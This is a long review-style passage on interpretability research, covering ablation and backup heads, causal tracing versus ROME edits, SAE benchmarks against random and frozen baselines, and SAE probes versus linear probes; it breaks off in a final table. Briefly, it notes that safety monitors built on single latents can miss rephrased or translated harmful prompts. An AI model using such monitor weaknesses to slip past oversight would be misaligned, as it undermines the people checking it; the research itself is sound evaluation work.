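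Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small resulted from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with spare components. But DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so backup behavior in that model must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

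When other parts of a network compensate for an ablated component, the damage from the ablation can understate that component's role. This is a problem for anyone who ranks components by such damage, including automatic methods that build circuits this way. The compensation McGrath and colleagues found was only partial, so the damage is still informative, but they suggest that networks may be more robust to losing the components that matter most. Their study covers one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablates whole layers, so it does not show which heads compensate for which.

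A network may also have several pathways active at once, each enough to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. Suppose two heads each send a signal of 1, and the output is the larger of the two signals. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing for sufficiency instead will reveal two separate circuits, each perfectly faithful.

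Ablating both heads together would reveal the redundancy, but researchers rarely know in advance which ones to combine. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 possible groups of three.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact in a model is where researchers have found it to be stored. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly.

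They used causal tracing to locate each fact. They added random noise to the model's input for the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They changed the fact with ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The paper that introduced ROME had used causal tracing, averaged over many facts, to decide which layer to edit.

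Edits were no more successful in layers where tracing had located the fact than in other layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

The low correlation is partly a ceiling effect. On average, ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But edits worked even in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

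Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task. Tracing results did predict editing success to some extent when the task closely resembled tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible improvement. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, whether or not the layer had any role in recalling the fact. Such an edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but its success does not show where the fact was stored.

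Causal tracing may still locate facts correctly. A model could store a fact in one layer, and an edit to a later layer could override it. The explanation is also based on a different model than the one Hase and colleagues edited, so other causes may have contributed to their result.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

All of these cases involve large models, where researchers can test only a fraction of the possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The networks learned logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

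A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These algorithms always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps, so a researcher might hope to learn which one the network uses by looking inside it.

Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual research strategies. The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts. Many circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, in which its neurons stood for different logical steps. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. A match is perfect if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding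 activations. Both algorithms they tried on the XOR network matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

They count two explanations as incompatible if both serve the same purpose at the same level of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Disagreements over algorithms are more troubling than disagreements over location, because a network with redundant pathways could run one algorithm in two places. Both locations would then be correct, and the only mistake would be to call either of them the whole mechanism.

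The experiments show that a perfect score on these criteria does not guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers have checked every alternative. They don't show whether the problem gets better or worse as models get larger. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a perfect score rules out fewer explanations than it would on a richer task. Researchers can test a language model on far more inputs, but it also has far more possible circuits.

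Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search. Causal abstraction treats an algorithm as an explanation of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Comparing the two requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, but the theory does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, maps of unlimited complexity can align any neural network with any algorithm. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the result extends to networks with random weights.

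Control tasks exposed a similar problem in probes. If each input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input from that trace and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The researcher then finds the algorithm even though the map, rather than the model, is carrying it out.

### Allowing fewer explanations

Allowing only simple maps answers Sutter's proof, which depends on unrestricted ones. But researchers then need a reason to believe that models encode the relevant information in a simple form. If only linear maps are allowed, the conclusion depends on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, which is the kind of assumption that Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to disclose. If nonlinear maps are allowed, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

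Requiring explanations to be linear does not prevent Makelov's illusion, which can occur with a single direction, about the simplest linear explanation possible. Searching in the residual stream helps more, because every signal from earlier layers at that position has to pass through it. Preferring small circuits would eliminate some of the candidates that Méloux and colleagues found, but a trained network may not use the smallest circuit that could perform the task, and backup heads suggest that some networks don't.

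*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the admissible explanations when many models fit the same data, as with probes and SAEs. When a network really has several sufficient pathways, it recommends more varied interventions, such as ablating components together. In the two-dimensional example, the extra intervention replaced the whole activation. Such tests can rule out only rival explanations that researchers have already thought of.

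Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to correct a fact can use any edit that works on new phrasings and leaves other facts unchanged, regardless of where the model stored the original. But an auditor certifying that a model can no longer produce some dangerous output has to know about every pathway that could produce it, and one successful intervention cannot show that all of them have been found.

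## Do trained SAEs do better than random ones?

No one has a list of a model's true features, so researchers score SAEs indirectly, on tasks a good SAE should do well. Critics have tested whether these scores fall when the model is untrained or parts of the SAE are frozen during training.

### How researchers score an SAE

The most basic measure is explained variance, which compares the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the original activation $x$:

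$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Korznikov and colleagues use a version of automated interpretation in which a language model describes a latent after reading up to 15 of the passages that activate it most. A second copy of the model gets only the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second copy's accuracy, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

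Sparse probing measures whether an SAE concentrates a concept in a few latents. Researchers choose a concept, such as a profession or a language, and find the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without it. They then train a linear probe on only the top one or top five of these latents. (Whether this beats an ordinary probe on the full activation is a separate dispute.)

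Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact in the model's output and leave related facts alone. In the RAVEL test, researchers take the model's activation at the word "Paris" and replace some of its latents' values with those from "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. Ideally, the model will then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

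*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, collects these and several other tests, and has become the usual way to compare SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite and advised researchers to stop using two of its tests. In one, spurious correlation removal, researchers deliberately train a biased classifier, for example on data in which all doctors are male. They then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether ablating the latents for one class damages only the probe for that class. When Chanin ablated 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones.

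The remaining tests are more sensible but often too noisy to detect the small differences researchers use them to measure. Chanin trained four similar SAEs with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

### SAEs trained on random networks

The random-network check that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps can also be used on SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the same models. In some copies, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In others, they randomized everything except the trained input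 and output token vectors. They also used Pythia's own weights from before training.

A further control fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word never had the same input vector twice. An SAE should find nothing describable in that case.

A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the AUCs for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar. The gap in interpretability was larger in small models, which fits an earlier Anthropic study where such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

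The latents themselves were less similar. One latent from a fully randomized network was most active on the token "Stark", whether it came from Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. A random network has not learned what these names refer to, but it turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. Single-token latents are easy to describe, so they can score well.

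Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models. It tended to be lower in randomized models, where latents did not become more complex with depth. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

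Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield such describable latents. One is that language is already sparse, since any given text involves only a few of all possible concepts, and a random network preserves this. If the input is a sparse combination $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

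$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse $z$ is the same. The other possible explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. In a toy experiment, SAEs reconstructed a random network's outputs with nearly as little activity when its inputs were unstructured noise as when they were sparse. Heap and colleagues do not decide which explanation matters more for whole language models.

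Heap and colleagues' result is less damaging to SAEs than the comparable result was to Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depended on the model's weights. The SAE latents did differ between trained and random models, but their average interpretability scores didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones. But researchers can't cite a high average score as evidence of this without also giving the score for a randomized copy of the same model.

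### Tests with known features

Researchers can test directly whether an SAE finds the right features if they create the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, then built each artificial activation by combining about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the same number of latents and the same target for how many should be active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

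When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE architectures explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, found three out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. In a more realistic version, some features were active in one sample out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four architectures then explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all from among the most common features.

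These SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well even though most of their directions were wrong. This is possible because 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space provide many ways to approximate a vector with 20 of them. The test does not measure what share of features SAEs recover in real models. It is easier than the real task because the features occur independently of one another, but harder because the number of active features is 20 percent of the number of dimensions. In Korznikov's main experiments on a real model, the SAEs used 160 latents at a time in 2,304 dimensions, or about 7 percent.

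Chanin got better recovery on a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features, some of which could occur only together with others. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and paired their latents with true features. The average cosine similarity of the pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs. This measure is more lenient than Korznikov's count, because unpaired features do not lower the average.

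Chanin also checked whether benchmark scores tracked how well the SAEs matched the true features. Sparse probing did reasonably well. For features the SAEs had room to represent, its rank correlation with match quality was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE was over 99 percent accurate, so the test could no longer separate mediocre SAEs from good ones. Spurious correlation removal did much worse. It ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

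So a probing score can help researchers choose between SAEs even though a high score doesn't show that either one has found most of the features. Korznikov's main experiment on real activations concerns the use of scores to judge how well an SAE does in absolute terms.

### Partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and compared them with SAEs in which one part could not learn freely:

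- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, each latent responds to a random direction in the activations, though the SAE can still learn a threshold for the response and the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

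In their summary, these baselines "match" trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these are the best results from different baselines. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen SAE. The separate results for the BatchTopK architecture on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds, are more mixed:

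| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The probing scores make the baselines look closer to the trained SAE than they are, because guessing already scores 0.5. With five latents, the trained SAE scores 0.35 above guessing and the soft-frozen SAE scores 0.22 above it. For this comparison, Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations, so even that decoder is not purely random. With uniformly random directions, its single-latent score is 0.669.

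The gap of 0.03 in single-latent probing is still small. Chanin found that scores vary so much when this test is repeated on the same SAE that a difference below 0.035 between two single runs is unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random latents do so well because, among 73,728 of them, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test selects those few.

Trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The comparisons covered both language models, two architectures and five kinds of frozen SAE. With only three seeds, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained and frozen SAEs are equal.

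On Llama and on a later layer of Gemma, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on editing, and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen SAE on Llama scored 0.485 even though it had evidently failed to train, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. This is likely because an edit with no effect fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others, which averages out at about 0.5. The trained and frozen SAEs probably score alike at these layers because none of them can edit facts well. Only layer 12 of Gemma gives a useful comparison, and there the trained SAE clearly beats both fully frozen versions and ties with the soft-frozen one.

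### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

Much therefore depends on whether the soft-frozen SAE counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such an SAE has almost no chance of representing a given feature. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of its 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature.

But a latent could align with a feature partially. If $r$ is its starting direction, the constraint allows

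$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so training can choose a $u$ that is almost exactly that feature. The latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a blurred version of any feature.

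Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. In the table below, the second column gives the cosine that a typical latent could reach with a chosen feature, by the reasoning above. The other columns give their results for BatchTopK on layer 12. The frozen SAE in this table has uniformly random directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
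|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | about 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing get only slightly worse as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The comparison between 0.95 and fully frozen is more informative, because letting the directions move even slightly raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. A small amount of learning therefore accounts for much of the soft-frozen SAE's success.

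The encoder also learns freely in both the soft-frozen and frozen-decoder SAEs. It determines which texts activate a latent, which is all that automated interpretation and sparse probing measure. An SAE with random decoder directions can therefore legitimately score well on interpretability if its encoder learns to respond to recognisable things. The frozen-encoder SAE is a better null model for interpretability. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

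Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that SAEs may represent concepts through groups of latents rather than individually. They answer that trained SAEs have only a modest advantage over random ones even when a probe can use five latents. On layer 12, however, the advantage is larger with five latents than with one, which gives the objection some support.

The frozen SAEs show that respectable scores are possible with large parts of the dictionary fixed at random, so a score means little until researchers know what a frozen version gets. This doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues also describe their conclusion as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture train all three frozen versions alongside it.

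### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

If SAEs found a model's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. According to Chanin, the SAEs shared only about 30 percent of their latents.

Many of the others may be different descriptions of the same thing. Two SAEs could divide the same small region of activation space along different directions, just as two people can locate any point on a map with different pairs of axes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that support this. Lan and co-workers found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across language models. Gerasimov and co-workers found that latents which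 change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. This makes the instability less alarming, but it also means there is no particular reason to treat an individual latent in such a subspace as one of the model's features.

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the references on reconstruction and single-latent probing. The researchers then paired each SAE's latents with the reference latents, using both their encoder and decoder directions, and counted only strongly aligned pairs as strict matches. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of latents matched at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million.

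Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores but almost no strictly matching latents. This is more direct evidence than the frozen baselines provide that the scores do not determine a unique dictionary. More data clearly helped, but Ghosh and colleagues' proof that it will eventually make two SAEs converge relies on certain conditions. One is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, and nobody has shown that this holds for language models.

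Latents can also change with the size of the dictionary. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. The title of a 2025 paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues states their view: *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If the general latent disappears whenever the dictionary grows, no size gives the right list of features.

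In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) dispute this pessimistic reading. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse features, and prove that, with suitable sparsity and training data, larger SAEs should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Most latents in a small SAE should then persist in larger ones, and a general feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its special cases.

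They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, whereas directions from principal component analysis, an older method, mostly did not match. In some cases, however, general concepts vanished at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones.

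These results make it harder to dismiss all latents as accidents of training, but they come from embedding models and may not hold for the activations inside a chatbot. Persistence alone also doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned. SAEs on a random network might repeatedly find the same latents for common words, because those words recur in any collection of text. A convincing latent should therefore pass both Peng and colleagues' test and Heap's test, since they address different doubts.

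### Latents that miss cases

A latent can persist across SAEs and still be inactive on many texts where its concept is present. One cause is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption* (2025). Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", since it starts with L. But the SAE can activate fewer latents by building the L direction into the lion latent and leaving the general latent off.

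Absorption lowers the training loss. If the two directions have length one and are at right angles, and "lion" has an activation of 1 along each, two separate latents have a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent pointing midway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The general latent's top examples all start with L, so it will still look convincing to anyone who reads them, but it will have unpredictable exceptions. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

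Rewording a text can also switch a latent off. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They used GPT-2 and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents for each activation. Common latents nearly always stayed active. Rare latents stayed active 64.5 percent of the time when the SAE kept 32 latents, and 49.7 percent when it kept 128.

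Huang and colleagues explain that allowing more latents makes them less reliable because many rare latents only just make the cutoff, and the scores around the cutoff become more crowded as it moves down the ranking. A small change in wording is then enough for other latents to outrank them. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who chose the SAE with the best explained variance would have chosen the one with the least reliable rare latents. Some of these latents may respond to wording itself, in which case a paraphrase should turn them off. Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem with an extra training objective, which raised the rate for rare latents by nearly nine percentage points on new texts.

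### Does instability matter if latents only suggest hypotheses?

Some researchers use SAEs to find hypotheses and then test them by other means. Suppose a latent leads someone to suspect that a chatbot treats questions from apparent beginners differently. They could write matched questions that seem to come from beginners and experts, and compare the answers. If the difference is real, it doesn't matter that an SAE trained with another seed would not have had the latent.

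Instability still matters when researchers use SAEs to find hypotheses, because one SAE may yield only some of the hypotheses that several would. Researchers should therefore train more than one and combine the results. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will also produce some patterns that fit the original texts only by chance, so researchers need to test the hypotheses on new data.

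Instability is harder to dismiss for researchers who treat latents as parts of the model. A circuit diagram made of latents may change if an SAE trained with another seed divides the same activations differently, and a safety monitor that relies on one latent may miss cases because of absorption or a reworded prompt. These researchers need evidence that a latent recurs across training runs and is active whenever its concept is present.

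Heap's result matters even for someone who uses SAEs only to get ideas. A latent that would also appear in an SAE trained on a random network may reveal an interesting pattern in the text, which is useful for studying the text, but it gives no reason to suspect that the model has learned anything about that pattern.

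## Do SAE latents detect known concepts better than simple probes?

Even an SAE that clearly beats a random one may not be worth using. An engineer who wants to detect spam or dangerous requests usually has labelled examples and can train a linear probe on them with little computation, whereas training an SAE on a large model takes a lot. The extra computation would be worthwhile if probes on SAE latents were more accurate than probes on the raw activations.

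There was a good reason to expect SAE latents to help. An activation in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, has about 3,500 numbers. An ordinary linear probe, which researchers call dense because it uses all of them, therefore has about 3,500 weights to fit. With only 50 emails labelled as spam or not spam, a huge number of directions will separate the two groups perfectly, and many will rely on accidental patterns, such as the spam in this sample being longer. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE latents, so it has fewer ways to fit such patterns. If one latent represents advertising language, the probe might use it. The sparse probe should therefore overfit less, and its advantage should be largest when data are scarce, when some labels are wrong, or when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

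There were also reasons to doubt that SAE latents would do better than simple probes. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the latents may lack some relevant information. Researchers also have to use the labelled examples to choose the latents, and when there are few examples, a latent can match the concept by chance.

### A contest on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the hypothesis on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as predicting whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token.

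For the SAE probes, they passed this activation through the encoder of an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained. They chose latents as in the usual sparse probing test, but kept the top 16 or 128. They then fitted a logistic regression to these latents, which turns a weighted sum of their values into a probability. They used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

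They compared these probes with five baselines that used the raw activation:

- logistic regression, which is the standard linear probe
- logistic regression after compressing the activation to its main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings of each baseline. Plain logistic regression most often came out on top.

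### The quiver of arrows

With so many probes and datasets, it would be easy to find an SAE probe that happens to do well on a particular test set. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. They call their procedure the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow:

1. Train all the baselines and score them on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.
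2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the collection, pick the best method on the validation data again, and record its test AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

In symbols, the value of adding the SAE probes to a set of baselines $P$ is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P \,\cup\, \text{SAE}} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

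where each term is the test score of whichever method did best on validation data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The engineer would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02. If the SAE probe instead scored 0.90 and 0.93, the engineer would stick with the baseline and gain nothing, even though the SAE probe was better on the test data. A researcher who picked the winner on the test data would report a gain of 0.03 in the second case and no loss in the first.

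In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was the best method on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate methods slightly lowered average test performance.

Parts of the setup favoured one method over the other. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but they used test results to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which favours the SAE probes. They also acknowledge that entering several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will look good on validation data by luck, which counts against SAEs. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, without the quiver, the SAE probe still had the lower average.

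### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

SAE probes added little when clean data was plentiful, so the main test of the hypothesis was how they did in harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50 percent. Adding SAE probes to the quiver gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity or imbalance. They could not use the quiver to test wrong labels, because it relies on validation labels and those were wrong too. Instead, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better on average.

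In each of these conditions, SAE probes were chosen for as many as 40 datasets at some settings. This is weak evidence that they are better, because with very few examples most methods had a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe.

They repeated these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs of a different design. SAE probes did better on a few datasets than they had on Gemma, but again brought no overall improvement. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, tested on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, newer designs probed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. A newer design would therefore probably not have changed the result.

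The two lead authors had reported more encouraging results in a blog post a few months earlier. Across about 60 datasets and many training sizes, their SAE probe had beaten the best baseline 27 percent of the time, and 35 percent of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. It did better still when many labels were wrong. They concluded at the time that SAE probes were a useful addition to existing methods.

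A win rate of 27 percent is useful only if people can tell in advance which cases the SAE probe will win. In the earlier results, its largest wins and largest losses both came when data were scarce, so using it was risky. The quiver measures whether validation data can identify the winning cases, and they could not do so reliably. Several apparent advantages also disappeared once the baselines received as much effort as the SAE probes. For example, SAE latents had helped find flaws in datasets, but ordinary probes revealed the same flaws. The SAEs also changed between the post and the paper, so stronger baselines may not explain the whole reversal.

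### Why a perfect latent failed in French

Kantamneni and colleagues also built or borrowed out-of-distribution test sets for eight of the tasks. In some they translated the text, and in others they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

The "living room" task shows one way this can happen. A single latent detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, and a language model had described it as responding to mentions of living rooms. On French text, its AUC fell to 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the phrase in English and inactive on it in French. The latent seems to represent something closer to the English phrase than to the concept of a living room.

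Another possible explanation was that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. To test this, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the OOD score on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but scores had dropped by much more between familiar and unfamiliar data. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. For the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet that latent had the highest AUC of the eight in French.

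An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), found the opposite. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. When they translated the test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the ordinary probe 0.90. They had trained their SAE mostly on biology text, while Gemma Scope's SAEs were general-purpose and trained mainly on English. This might explain the different results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the SAE's training data.

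### Reading the whole text

Bricken and colleagues also found a slight advantage for SAE probes on some untranslated prompts, and called their results preliminary. For each latent, their probes used the highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling), rather than only the activation at the last token. This can make a large difference. If someone asks about a pathogen in the second sentence of a long message and ends by thanking the model, the activation at the last token may carry little information about the question, whereas max-pooling keeps the strongest activation wherever it occurs.

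With max-pooling, the SAE probes did about as well as ordinary probes or slightly better on prompts written by a language model, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues also trained a probe on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the probe on the latents, so the latents' good performance did not mean that they had captured everything relevant to the task. This result surprised the researchers. They did not investigate the cause, but they mentioned the possibility that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, which would leave a remnant of every latent's direction in the residual.

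Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling for the ordinary probes too, but this is a poor way to combine raw activations. A latent's maximum over a text is informative because the latent is supposed to mean something by itself. A single number in a raw activation usually doesn't, and taking each number's maximum separately mixes values from unrelated tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline better suited to raw activations, the attention probe. It learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and computes

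$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The direction $v$ works like a linear probe at every token, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. In the message about a pathogen, a well-trained $q$ would give most of the weight to the second sentence and almost none to the thanks at the end. Bricken and colleagues had suggested this kind of pooling but had not tried it.

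| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets won by the SAE probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2 |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6 |
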